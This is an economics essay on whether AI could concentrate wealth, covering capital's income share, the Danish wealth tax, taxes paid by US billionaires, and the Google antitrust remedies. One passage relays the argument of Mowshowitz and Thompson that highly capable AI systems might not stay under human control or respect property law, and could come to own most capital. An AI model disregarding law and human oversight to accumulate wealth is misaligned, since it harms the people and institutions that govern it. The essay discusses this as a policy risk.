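Albrecht, an economist, accepts that AI may make it easier to substitute capital for labor and so raise capital's share of income. But he argues that this share need not reach 100 percent. It could rise from 30 percent to 70 and stop, with workers still earning the rest.

Albrecht sees two ways for labor's share to fall to zero. In one, capital and labor become perfect substitutes, leaving no task in which people have a comparative advantage. He writes that labor would then be worthless however much capital existed. But in the standard equation, perfect substitution keeps the wage in a fixed ratio to the return on a machine, so labor's share disappears only as machines multiply or improve.

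In the other, people keep some advantages but capital grows without limit. For this to happen, the elasticity must be above 1, and investors must also earn enough on each new machine to cover depreciation and make it worth postponing their own spending. If the return falls below that threshold, for example because of a shortage of land or energy, accumulation stops, labor keeps part of the income, and capital per worker might never rise a hundredfold.

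AI may raise the return that new capital must earn to attract investment. Rapid progress makes last year's equipment obsolete, and Albrecht considers depreciation of 30 percent a year plausible for the most advanced AI hardware. If investors also want a 3 percent annual return for waiting, new capital must earn more than 33 percent a year before depreciation, however much capital already exists.

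That condition is demanding but not impossible. A robot factory that produced its own value in new equipment every year would earn about 100 percent before depreciation. Old machines become obsolete when the same money buys a better one, and that benefit partly offsets the loss in their value. Albrecht acknowledges that fast progress raises both the return and the threshold, and that the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Nobody has measured either effect for an economy run largely by AI.

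Whether capital's share of national income reaches 70 or 100 percent matters less for concentration of influence than for wages. A group that owns 40 percent of all capital receives 16 percent of national income from it when capital's share is 40 percent, and 28 percent when capital's share is 70 percent. Ownership can also keep concentrating after total capital stops growing, since people who save more can buy assets from people who save less. Albrecht's argument gives good reason to expect that workers would keep some income, but much less reason to expect that wealth inequality would stop growing.

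According to Albrecht, the AI policy researcher Séb Krier also thinks a small change in conditions would rule out the zero-labor economy. Krier has warned that long-range predictions about AI rest on many assumptions, any of which could change the result. If a forecast needs five independent conditions and each is 80 percent likely, it has a 33 percent chance of being right. This is a reason to give less weight to the zero-labor forecast, though the milder forecast of a higher capital share needs fewer conditions.

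People might also still want other people to do things for them. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Alex Imas, who heads work on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, called this part of the economy the "relational sector." He used the term for more than ballet dancers and baristas. For example, a clinic could automate a doctor's paperwork, phone calls and analysis, but patients might still pay extra for a doctor to deliver the diagnosis and support them. Human time would remain scarce, and rising wealth would push up its price.

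In an experiment, Imas and his colleagues asked people how much real money they would pay for an art print. When only one copy existed, people valued a human-made print much more than an AI-made one. When there were 500 copies, the value of the human-made print fell sharply, while the value of the AI print didn't change. Imas thinks buyers wanted a connection with the artist. If so, demand for human work may be strong where it is personal and weak where it is mass-produced. One experiment with prints can't show how much of an economy's spending would go to personal human work, and Imas said economists lack the data to tell.

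Trammell replied by imagining an economist in Mongolia around 1400, who might have expected machines to satisfy all demand for horses, yogurt and yurts, leaving people to spend their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects AI to have a similar effect but said it could go either way. If people quickly got all the automated goods they wanted, those goods would become so cheap that capital's share could fall. Computing has followed that pattern for decades, with its share of spending shrinking even as the number of transistors has grown enormously. But renting Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, now costs more than it did three years ago, even though better chips are available.

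Lasting demand for human work would preserve part of the balancing loop, but only when owners spend their money. An owner who reinvests 80 percent of the income from a fortune in robot factories has at most 20 percent left to spend on doctors, tutors and musicians. The owners whose wealth grows fastest would therefore contribute the least to wages.

### Who would own the capital?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agrees in *Dos Capital* that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but finds them implausible. Trammell and Patel assume that people survive, keep owning most capital and make their own investment decisions, and that governments and AI systems respect human property rights indefinitely. Mowshowitz sees no reason to expect any of this once AI systems are far more capable than people. He argues that if the law let AI systems own property, the best investors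 among them would soon own nearly everything, and that if it didn't, AI systems might not respect the law.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson makes a similar point in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. He finds it odd to imagine AI with such fantastic abilities still under human control and subject to 2025 property law. He thinks an AI that people can't control is more realistic. If abundance came instead, he would expect ideas about property to change considerably.

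These objections don't make concentration less likely, but they change who might end up with the wealth. They also matter for policy, because a tax on capital works only if owners comply with tax law. A society that waited until AI systems controlled most capital might be unable to collect the tax.

Mowshowitz also questions whether inequality would matter in a very rich world. He says he would happily live without aging on a thousand times his present wealth while other people owned galaxies, provided the political system was stable. But he takes the opposing argument seriously because wealth can buy power, and he quotes the investor Paul Graham, who used to say that technology billionaires didn't tilt elections, pay for pardons or buy news outlets to promote their views. Graham still thinks most of them don't, but says he has now seen all three.

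### From money to policy and back

Kulveit and colleagues describe how wealth and political influence could reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI have a reason to push governments and the public to favor it. Their profits pay for that influence, and friendlier policy then increases their profits. A government that tried to protect workers would face companies whose political resources were growing because they were replacing workers.

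Tax law could strengthen these loops by making human workers more expensive relative to AI. Employers and workers pay income tax and social security contributions on human labor, and employers must also meet minimum wages and safety standards. Few comparable costs apply to AI. For example, a worker might cost an employer $100,000 a year, including $20,000 in tax, while an AI service does the same job for $90,000. The worker would be cheaper without the tax, but with it the company saves $10,000 a year by switching to AI, and can spend some of that money lobbying to keep the law as it is. If the lobbying succeeds, other companies have the same incentive to switch.

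Culture is also part of the loop. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic power shapes the stories people hear about technology and work, and that those stories affect what people buy and how they vote. Expectations can have a similar effect, even without lobbying. If students avoid training for jobs they expect AI to take, and employers stop paying for it, the supply of skilled people shrinks, which makes automation more attractive.

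The effect on concentration could be large even if each step is small. Suppose the group with 20 percent of all wealth and a growth advantage of 2 points wins policies worth another point of growth for every further 10 percent of all wealth it acquires. Its advantage is then 4 points when it holds 40 percent and 8 points when it holds 80 percent. It reaches 40 percent after about 35 years, compared with 49 if its advantage had stayed at 2 points, and 80 percent after about 65 years instead of 139. Political influence shortens the first stage by less than a third and the whole process by more than half. Growth accelerates in the same way in Boghosian and Börgers's version of the wealth-exchange model, where the oligarchs' advantage rises with their wealth.

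These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much growth a given amount of political influence buys. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism but don't estimate its strength. Money may also provoke opposition. A backlash against the rapid AI build-out helped decide the American midterm elections of November 2026, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). This kind of loop could therefore stall while voters are paying attention, although a tax break or a weakened rule may remain after they lose interest.

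### The US labor share in late 2026

If AI were already making labor less scarce, workers would probably be receiving a smaller share of income, and they are. The US labor share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). It was 53.7 percent a quarter earlier and 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*).

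Employee pay and benefits have also reached a low as a share of gross domestic income, at 49.6 percent in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The year 2026 is on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. This figure covers employees across the whole economy, so it is not comparable with the Bureau's, which covers nonfarm businesses and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work. Neither figure means that pay has fallen, because workers' incomes can rise while profits rise faster.

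AI cannot have caused most of the decline in the US labor share, because the decline began long before companies started using generative AI. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, dates its start to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) traces it back to the 1980s. The latest drop was 0.9 points in one quarter, compared with an average of about 0.4 points a year since 2000, but quarterly figures are noisy.

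Some economists doubt that the labor share has been in long decline. Kulveit and colleagues, using a different dataset, describe the US labor share as stable at around 60 percent for over a century. Imas said in the interview with Patel that statisticians have changed their accounting methods over the past few decades, and cited a paper that finds no fall when the methods are held constant.

The economist Gregory Daco told Fortune (2026) that recent productivity gains came from a decade of ordinary automation, cost control and capital spending. He thinks AI has so far added to concentration among companies, and he doesn't regard 50 percent as a floor for labor's share. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) lists early effects of AI among several possible explanations for why output grew by 1.7 percent in the second quarter while hours worked grew by only 0.3 percent. Barr sees "relatively little displacement"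 of workers by AI so far, but also signs that it may be replacing younger and less experienced workers in some sectors.

If AI lowers the labor share, the measure also won't show why. Workers could lose income because machines do their jobs, or because a few companies gain enough market power to charge higher prices and keep the profits. Barr worries about both. He thinks the gains could spread widely if competition makes AI cheap, but could go mainly to investors if a handful of companies dominate. Breaking up a dominant company might help if the cause is market power, but it wouldn't restore demand for workers whom machines had replaced.

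Productivity growth and supply chains are better evidence of whether labor scarcity is ending. If machines could multiply without workers, the economy should grow faster and faster, but American productivity rose by an unremarkable 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics release *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. A factory with almost no workers may still depend on the people who mined its materials and built its machines. When Trammell counts labor along the whole supply chain, capital receives about half the value of American computers and electronics, a share that has been very stable. He says that no product has yet been completely automated in this sense.

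## What have progressive and inheritance taxes done to concentration?

A tax on capital income slows the growth of a fortune by taking part of each year's return before the owner can reinvest it. In the earlier example, a group with 20 percent of all wealth saves 80 percent of its income, and at a 5 percent return its wealth grows by 4 percent a year while everyone else's grows by 2 percent. A 25 percent tax on the group's capital income would cut its growth to 3 percent if it still saved 80 percent of its after-tax income. With the gap in growth rates halved, the group would hold about 29 percent of all wealth after 50 years instead of about 40 percent, and it would take a century to reach 40 percent.

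A wealth tax of 1 percent a year would have the same effect if the group paid it out of savings. A 40 percent inheritance tax due once, in year 30, would too, but the group's share would climb to 31 percent, drop to 21 percent when the heirs paid, and climb again to 29 percent by year 50.

Inheritance tax weakens as people live longer. A 40 percent tax is equivalent to taxing a fortune about 1.7 percent a year if it passes to heirs every 30 years, but half as much if it passes every 60. Blanchet (2022), in *Uncovering the Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution*, simulated progressive and inheritance taxes for the United States and found the same weakness in estate taxes.

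This arithmetic assumes that owners save as before, report their wealth honestly and stay where they are.

### The Danish wealth tax

Denmark offers some of the best evidence on how rich people respond to wealth taxes. Until 1997, it taxed household wealth above a threshold that only about the richest 2 percent reached. The rate was 2.2 percent until the late 1980s, equivalent to a 50 percent tax on capital income if wealth earns 4.4 percent a year. Starting in 1989, the government cut the rate to 1 percent and doubled the threshold for couples. Parliament passed the bill within two months of its introduction, so people had little time to prepare.

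Jakobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Wealth Taxation and Wealth Accumulation*, used this reform to make two comparisons. The first was between couples who had owed the tax but fell below the new threshold and single people with the same wealth, who still owed it at the lower rate. After eight years, the reform had raised the couples' taxable wealth by about 19 percent relative to that of the single people.

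The second comparison, among the richest 1 percent, used Denmark's cap on a person's total tax bill, which was 78 percent of taxable income. People at the cap paid no extra tax on additional wealth before or after the reform, so the rate cut gave them no new reason to save. Over eight years, the reform raised the taxable wealth of people below the cap by 31 percent relative to people at the cap. This comparison is less reliable because people at the cap were much richer and held more of their wealth in shares. The economists also had to assume that any differences between the groups' trends before 1989 would have continued in a straight line.

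A tax cut leaves more money in an account even if its owner does nothing, but this accounts for only about a tenth of the effect on the couples and a fifth of the effect on the very rich. The rest came from changes in behavior. When Jakobsen and colleagues fitted a model to these results and projected the effects over 30 years, they grew to 30 percent for the couples and 65 percent for the very rich. For the very rich, that is about 1.7 percentage points of extra growth a year from a tax cut of 1.2 points.

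Tax records can't show how much of this was real saving. Banks and other institutions reported most assets directly to the government, and few households reported wealth just below the threshold, where more might have clustered if hiding wealth were easy. But people reported their cash, private company shares and foreign assets themselves, and they could give money to their children without reporting it. Of the 31 percent effect on the very rich, about 6 points came automatically from the lower tax. The other 25 could be any mixture of extra saving, fewer gifts and less avoidance. If most of it came from less avoidance, the old tax had limited large fortunes much less than the 31 percent figure suggests.

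Abolishing Denmark's wealth tax also had no obvious effect on national inequality. The richest 1 percent held about 20 percent of wealth in Denmark in 2012, compared with almost 40 percent in the United States, and the gap between the two countries widened after the abolition. Jakobsen and colleagues think that other changes hid the effect, especially the growth of pension savings, which are spread fairly equally among Danes. Their results also cover only people who were already rich, so their method can't detect whether a wealth tax discourages people from starting companies.

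### Why the distribution changes slowly

Even a tax that slows every large fortune may take decades to change the distribution of wealth. In standard models, luck moves each fortune up or down every year, the typical fortune slips back relative to the economy, and a floor stops anyone from falling too far. Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues (2016), in *The Dynamics of Inequality*, worked out how quickly such a distribution settles into a new shape after growth rates change. In the simplest case, the remaining distance shrinks at a yearly rate of

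λ = σ² / (8η²)

where σ is the typical size of the yearly ups and downs and η measures inequality at the top once the distribution has settled. They derived this for incomes but say that their conclusions carry over to similar models of wealth.

Suppose that σ is 30 percent and that the richest 0.1 percent hold 45 percent of the wealth of the richest 1 percent. A wealth tax that lowers the annual growth of wealth by one percentage point would eventually reduce that share to 37 percent. But the distribution would take about 20 years to move halfway to its new shape, and the very top would take longer. A society that taxes large fortunes only once inequality becomes alarming would wait decades more for the full effect.

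The standard models may underestimate how quickly concentration can change, since they can't explain why American inequality has risen so fast. Gabaix and colleagues show that change is much faster if some people's incomes grow unusually quickly for years, or if growth depends on how much someone already has. Blanchet explains the speed by arguing that people move into and out of the top more often than earlier models assumed. A progressive tax also makes growth depend on how much someone has, so it might act faster than the formula suggests.

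Economists disagree about how much tax cuts contributed to the rise in U.S. wealth concentration. Hubmer, Krusell and Smith (2020) find in *Sources of U.S. Wealth Inequality* that the fall in tax progressivity from the late 1970s was the most important cause. Blanchet finds that higher saving by the rich mattered most, followed by higher returns and then by inequality in pay, while other factors, including inheritance, played a minor role. These findings are partly compatible, because lower taxes leave rich people with more to save, and Blanchet's method would count that money as saving.

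Blanchet also estimates that a tax on wealth above $50 million would raise the most money in the long run at a rate of about 12 percent. At that rate, it would collect only a quarter of what it would have raised if the fortunes had not responded. That response would be good for a government that wants smaller fortunes, provided they had really shrunk. But the estimate includes avoidance as well as lower saving, so some of the missing wealth would still exist.

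### What the richest Americans pay

*How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (Balkir, Saez and colleagues, 2025) matched the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans to their personal and business tax returns. From 2018 to 2020, the group paid about 24 percent of its income in tax, down from 30 percent in 2010–2017. The whole population paid 30 percent, and the people who earned the most from work paid 45 percent.

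These figures count a company's profits as its owners' income even if the company keeps the money. That makes a large difference, because the group's private corporations paid out less than a tenth of their profits as dividends. Many of the group's other businesses reported losses for tax purposes but profits in their accounts.

The economist David Splinter disputes the result in a comment summarized in Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter on how much tax billionaires pay* (2025). He accounts for family fortunes split across several relatives' tax returns, removes what he regards as double-counted capital income, and adds taxes he thinks the study missed. With these changes, the richest 400 pay a rate 13 percentage points above the overall average.

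A fortune's growth rate depends more directly on tax as a share of wealth. *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) finds that the state's billionaires paid about 1.1 percent of their wealth a year in all taxes from 2023 to 2025. Their wealth grew by about 30 percent a year during the AI boom, so abolishing these taxes would have made little difference to its growth.

Growth was slower over the longer period from 1982 to 2026, when the average wealth of the richest 0.0002 percent of Californian families grew by 8.5 percent a year after inflation, while average family income grew by 1.4 percent. Halving that 7.1-point gap would have required an additional annual wealth tax of roughly 3.5 percent, even if nobody had changed their behavior. The wealth figures cover whichever families were richest at each date, so they include the fortunes of new founders as well as older fortunes.

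Income tax has little effect on founders who don't sell their shares. Boll and colleagues estimate that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, paid no California income tax on their stakes in its parent company in 2019, 2020 or 2023. Each man's share of the company's profits was about $10 billion over those three years. Rich people can also borrow against shares instead of selling them. Fortune (2026) reports that even some supporters of more progressive taxes think a one-time wealth tax would do little about this.

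Estate taxes haven't made up for it. Members of the Forbes 400 who died married paid 0.8 percent of their wealth in estate tax, and those who died single paid 7 percent. Spouses inherit tax-free, and taxable estates report values averaging about 30 percent of Forbes's estimates. In a typical year, estate and gift taxes from members who died came to 0.03 or 0.04 percent of the whole group's wealth. The 40 percent tax in the earlier example would take more than 40 times as much.

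### Moving out of reach

Owners can also move to avoid a tax. In 2026, a California ballot measure proposed a one-time 5 percent tax on billionaires' wealth, payable over five years. Boll and colleagues estimated that it could raise about $100 billion. Saez had given the campaign unpaid advice. *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act* put the figure at about $40 billion, partly because evidence from European wealth taxes suggests that nearly twice as many billionaires would leave as had publicly announced. Fortune reported the same figure from the Hoover Institution, a libertarian-leaning think tank, with a warning that lost income tax could eventually turn the gain into a loss. Voters rejected the measure, as ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reported, so the estimates will not be tested.

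The dispute is mainly about revenue. When a billionaire moves from California to Florida, California loses revenue, but the billionaire is no poorer and national concentration stays the same. Even if every billionaire had stayed, a one-time 5 percent tax would have taken about two months of their recent gains without changing how fast their wealth grows.

Some taxes are harder to escape by moving. California taxes a company's profits according to where its customers are. In an example from Boll and colleagues, Tesla would owe California tax on a fifth of its American profits if it sold a fifth of its American cars there, whether Elon Musk lived in California or Texas. Such a tax slows the growth of an owner's fortune by reducing the company's after-tax profits, but it takes the same proportion from small shareholders.

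### Taxing capital after full automation

If AI raises returns on capital, taxes that are equally strong today could later differ greatly in strength. The table follows the same group, with the same saving rates, and assumes the government spends the revenue rather than investing it.

| Tax on the top group | Its share of wealth after 50 years at a 5% return | Its share after 50 years at a 25% return |
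|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 97% |
| 25% of capital income | 29% | 75% |
| 1% of wealth a year | 29% | 96% |
| 40% of inheritances, due once in year 30 | 29% | 96% |

The capital income tax takes more when returns rise, so it still halves the gap, which is now 10 points rather than 2. The wealth tax takes one point in both cases. Even Denmark's 2.2 percent rate, which took half of a 4.4 percent return, would take less than a tenth of a 25 percent return. The inheritance tax comes too late, because the group already holds 83 percent of all wealth by year 30.

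Trammell and Patel nevertheless prefer taxing capital itself to taxing the income from it, because they think only redistributing capital would keep ownership widely shared. They expect two objections to redistribution to weaken under full automation. Governments would no longer need to let people keep large rewards to encourage work and entrepreneurship. Voters also tend to regard income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than pay. However, taxing capital would harm the economy more than it does now, because growth would depend on saving, which the tax discourages.

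They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and add to small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every baby. How much an inheritance tax reduces concentration depends on what the government does with the money. In the 25 percent example, the tax cuts the group's share in year 30 from 83 to 75 percent if the government spends the proceeds. If the government instead gives the assets to everyone else, and they keep them, the share falls to 50 percent.

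Trammell and Patel think that inheritance tax would discourage saving less than other capital taxes, because around half of what people leave is money they would have spent had they lived longer. The Danish evidence casts some doubt on this for the very rich. Very rich Danes kept accumulating wealth until about age 80 and tended to die near their peak, and Jakobsen and colleagues found that the wealth they held at the end of life responded strongly to tax. But the researchers couldn't tell whether these people wanted to provide for heirs or simply liked being rich. If they simply liked being rich, a tax due after death should deter them less.

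Consumption taxes would avoid some of these costs. Trammell and Patel note that in an economy where capital alone drives growth, a flat tax on spending, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, would not discourage saving. But it wouldn't stop ownership from becoming completely concentrated. Land and other natural resources can't move or shrink in response to a tax, but they earn only about 5 percent of global income, which limits how much a government could collect by taxing them.

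Another proposal is to make rich people spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations must. This would directly slow the growth of their fortunes, but it could backfire if they met the requirement by buying newspapers or funding campaigns, because they would turn their money into influence sooner.

All these plans except the land tax face the problem that capital can leave, and Trammell and Patel give three reasons why it would leave faster under full automation:

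- **Faster reinvestment.** Factories rarely move, but their owners can build the next one elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax. At a 5 percent return, putting all new investment in the other country takes around a decade to make its share twice as large. At a 100 percent return, it takes no more than a year. Equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete sooner speeds this up.
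- **No need for workers.** A company today has to stay near people with the right skills. Robot factories could operate almost anywhere.
- **Places without governments.** New technology might let companies produce in international waters or in space.

An international agreement would help, but could become harder to enforce. In 2010, the United States overcame Swiss banking secrecy by threatening foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America. Such threats work because tax havens have small economies. Under full automation, the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow all the others combined, and their threats would then have little effect on it.

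### Who bears a capital tax?

Albrecht objects that capital taxes would hurt workers as long as production still needs their labor. If a tax lowers the return on saving below what people want for postponing spending, they save less, and companies have less equipment. The remaining equipment then earns more, until savers receive as much after tax as before. Workers produce less and earn less because they have less equipment to use. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their capital but not from spending it.

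The loss could be large. If savers respond in exactly this way to a 10 percent tax on capital income, the elasticity of substitution is 1, and equipment doesn't wear out, wages eventually fall by about 7 percent when capital receives 40 percent of national income and by about 22 percent when it receives 70 percent. Albrecht adds that a tax shrinks the capital stock more if machines replace workers more easily. In his view, the same conditions that would let capital accumulate explosively would make taxing it ineffective.

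Workers could get most of this back if the government gave them all the revenue. They would then be about 0.6 percent worse off in the first case and 3.5 percent worse off in the second. But they would depend on the government for money they used to earn, which matters if their bargaining power is also declining.

Albrecht's result also requires savers to respond without limit to changes in the after-tax return. In Denmark, the estimated response was strong but limited. Over 30 years, a 1 percent fall in the after-tax return reduced the taxable wealth of the very rich by about 1.15 percent, including the effect of tax avoidance. If savers respond only this much, owners bear part of the tax.

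If Albrecht is right about savers, a flat capital tax would also fail as a damping tool, because the after-tax return would recover and large fortunes would grow as fast as before. A tax on only the largest fortunes should work better, because smaller, exempt savers could supply some of the missing capital. Pre-tax returns would then rise less, leaving the richest owners with lower after-tax returns. This process might take decades in a country where the poorer half of households own almost no shares.

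### Giving up wealth but keeping control

Wealth taxes can also reduce a founder's control, but only if selling shares means giving up votes. Suppose a founder owns 51 percent of a company with one vote per share. Selling a twentieth of that stake to pay a 5 percent wealth tax would leave the founder with about 48 percent of the votes, less than a majority.

Anthropic has separated wealth from voting control. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public lets its seven founders keep the deciding vote even if they give away 80 percent of their equity, as each has pledged to do. A trust whose members may not directly hold the company's stock elects most of the board. On almost everything else, the founders have 50.1 percent of the vote through a single share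 held by their joint company.

A founder who sold shares every year to pay a 5 percent wealth tax would have about a fifth of the original stake after 30 years, roughly what the pledge would leave. The tax would greatly reduce the founder's personal wealth, leaving less money for lobbying or buying news outlets, but it would not reduce the founders' power over the company. Giving everyone else the shares, as Trammell and Patel's reasoning suggests, would spread the profits but not that power. Under the filing, the founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the joint company for 90 days, regardless of how much stock they own.

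## Can antitrust and data portability weaken the lead of large AI companies?

Antitrust law and data portability rules act directly on companies, making it harder for them to turn this year's lead into a bigger one next year. A wealth tax on Anthropic's founders, by contrast, would leave their company as large as before. How well antitrust and portability rules work depends on what keeps a leading AI company ahead. Its data, revenue and own models can each help it extend its lead, and a rule that weakens one of these advantages may leave the others intact.

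### Data, revenue and research

In the data loop, people who use a product generate data that improves it, and the better product attracts more people. The best evidence comes from search. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), in the government's case against Google, describes a "flywheel" in which exclusive deals brought Google more queries than any rival, the queries improved its results, and better results brought in more users and advertising money. Google records which links people click, how long they hover over them and how quickly they come back, according to court findings reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*. One of its systems trains on 13 months of this data, and Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much.

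The evidence for chatbots is more limited. A click shows fairly clearly which result someone wanted, whereas a long conversation is harder to learn from. Much of a chatbot's ability also comes from training on public text and code, which rivals can collect too.

In the revenue loop, a company spends its profits on whatever brings in more customers. Google paid Apple an estimated $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, according to *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026). An AI company can spend its revenue on chips and data centers, which let it train better models and serve more people. It can also pay for these with money from investors. OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round in March 2025 while it was still losing money. Outside funding lets newcomers compete before they have many customers, but investors also like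 to back companies that are already ahead.

Catching up with the leading AI companies can be cheap. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of R1's underlying model cost less than $6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models of any kind.

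The value of a three-month lead depends on how fast AI improves. If a measure of capability doubles every year, the leader scores 19 percent higher than a follower three months behind. If it doubles every three months, the leader scores twice as high.

In the research loop, AI models help build their successors. Of the three loops, this one has the most room to accelerate. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had made one calculation used to train Gemini models 23 percent faster, which shortened the whole training run by 1 percent. That saving is small, but models have improved a great deal since 2025. Amodei, quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), writes that AI companies have for years used models to make their chips' calculations more efficient and to write code for filtering data. He says AI can't yet build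 its successor without human help, but may be able to in the near future.

### Licensing Bell's patents

In 1956, the American telephone monopoly Bell settled a 1949 government antitrust suit through a consent decree. The decree left the company intact but forced it to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those unrelated to telephones. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other owners. They found that the decree led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. In Watzinger and colleagues' 2017 working paper, follow-on innovation rose by 17 percent, mainly because of young and small companies.

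Bell's position in its own market probably explains the difference. An electronics company could use the patents in products that Bell didn't make. A maker of telephone equipment could use them too, but they helped it little because its most important potential customer was Bell, which ran most of the country's telephone network and had its own manufacturing arm. The government sued again in 1974, and Bell's break-up took effect in 1984.

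An order to license a leading AI model might produce a similar pattern. A hospital or a small software company could build on the model, but a company that wanted to train a better one would still need enough chips. The benefit might also be brief. Bell's patents stayed useful for years, but an AI model can fall behind within months, so if a case took seven years to settle, the licensed model would be obsolete. Companies that publish their models' weights already provide much of what a licensing order would, without the delay.

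### The search case against Google

The Department of Justice and 11 states accused Google, which handled about 90 percent of American searches, of using exclusive contracts to protect its search monopoly. The case is a good example of how long antitrust correction takes.

| Date | Step | Time since filing |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | The government files suit | None |
| September 2023 | A nine-week trial begins | 2 years 11 months |
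| August 2024 | The court rules that Google broke the law | 3 years 10 months |
| September 2025 | The court chooses the remedies | 4 years 11 months |
| December 2025 | The court enters its final judgment | 5 years 2 months |
| June 2026 | Most remedies take effect | 5 years 8 months |

The judgment lasts six years, and most of it took effect 180 days after the court entered it, according to PPC Land. Google must give qualified competitors some of the data behind its search index, such as a list of the pages it has crawled, the dates it added or updated them, and their spam scores. FindLaw describes this as a one-time release. Google must also share some of its data on how people interact with search results. While these competitors build their own search engines, they can buy Google's results and search advertisements on terms no worse than it offers other customers.

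To qualify, a competitor must meet security standards, pose no risk to national security and show every year that it still plans to compete. AI companies can apply, and the court expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to have no trouble getting recertified. The court included AI in the remedies to keep Google from extending its dominance in search to chatbots. But OpenAI is already a leading AI company, so a remedy for concentration in search could increase concentration in AI.

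A one-time copy of Google's search index removes part of the advantage Google has already built, but the copy loses value as the web changes. Sharing user data regularly would weaken the data loop itself, because each new search would help Google's rivals as well as Google. Much of the remedy's strength therefore depends on how often Google must share user data, which a technical committee will make recommendations about.

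The court left more of the revenue loop intact. It limited default agreements to one year and barred Google from making payments for one product depend on the placement of another, but it refused to ban the payments altogether because it expected a ban to harm other companies. It also refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports that state enforcers have asked an appeals court to ban the payments, arguing that Google is otherwise "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with its past gains.

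Data sharing was slow to begin even after the judgment. In early 2026, Google asked the court to suspend the sharing requirements while it appealed. The judge refused in May because sharing was "still months away" and could not yet cause irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly* (2026). Later that month, the court was still deciding how much of other companies' confidential information Google could see (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Order*, 2026). In October, Google urged the appeals court to throw out the verdict itself, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Both sides had asked for a hearing as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

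The delay in the search case was a little over five years, counting only the time from filing to final judgment. Under the delay limit described earlier, correction that slow can succeed only if the advantage grows by less than about 19 percent a year. That may be fast enough for search, a market the Department of Justice describes as frozen for over a decade. But if an AI company's lead doubled every two years, correction would have to take effect within about 2.9 years, which is about how long the search case took just to reach trial.

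The market also changed while the case went on. ChatGPT had not been released when the government sued, but by the time the court chose its remedies, chatbots had become a serious threat to search engines. The judge partly made up for the delay by including AI products in the remedies. But according to Vaheesan, who works for an advocacy group that filed briefs supporting the government, the judge also cited competition from AI as a reason to let Google keep paying for default placement.

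Google's advertising technology case moved faster, taking three years and eight months. The government sued in January 2023 and won in April 2025, but in September 2026 the judge declined to order a break-up. American agencies have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up major technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

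Vaheesan considers the remedies far too weak because they leave Google with the assets it used to break the law. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, argues that the remedies can succeed even if Google stays dominant. Both could be right, since a stronger Bing or DuckDuckGo might push Google to treat users and advertisers better while hardly reducing its profits or political influence.

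### Phone numbers and chat histories

Governments can require portability without proving that a company broke the law, so it can avoid most of the delay of an antitrust case. Some of the clearest evidence on portability comes from phone numbers. In November 2003, American mobile operators had to start letting customers keep their numbers when they switched operators. Park (2011), in *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability*, found that within seven months, average prices fell by about 1 percent for plans with the fewest minutes and about 7 percent for those with the most.

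Lower prices don't always reduce the market leader's share. Shi, Chiang and Rhee (2006), in *Price Competition with Reduced Switching Costs*, argued that phone number portability can make a market more concentrated, and found support for this in Hong Kong. If calls within a network are cheaper, customers who can switch easily have a reason to join the largest one. A chatbot that improves as more people use it might benefit from data portability in the same way.

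Since 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has let people obtain a machine-readable copy of the personal data they gave a company, and have it sent directly to another company where technically feasible. But the other company doesn't have to accept the data or do anything useful with it. In a 2020 review, the European Commission wrote that the potential of this right to data portability was still not fully used.

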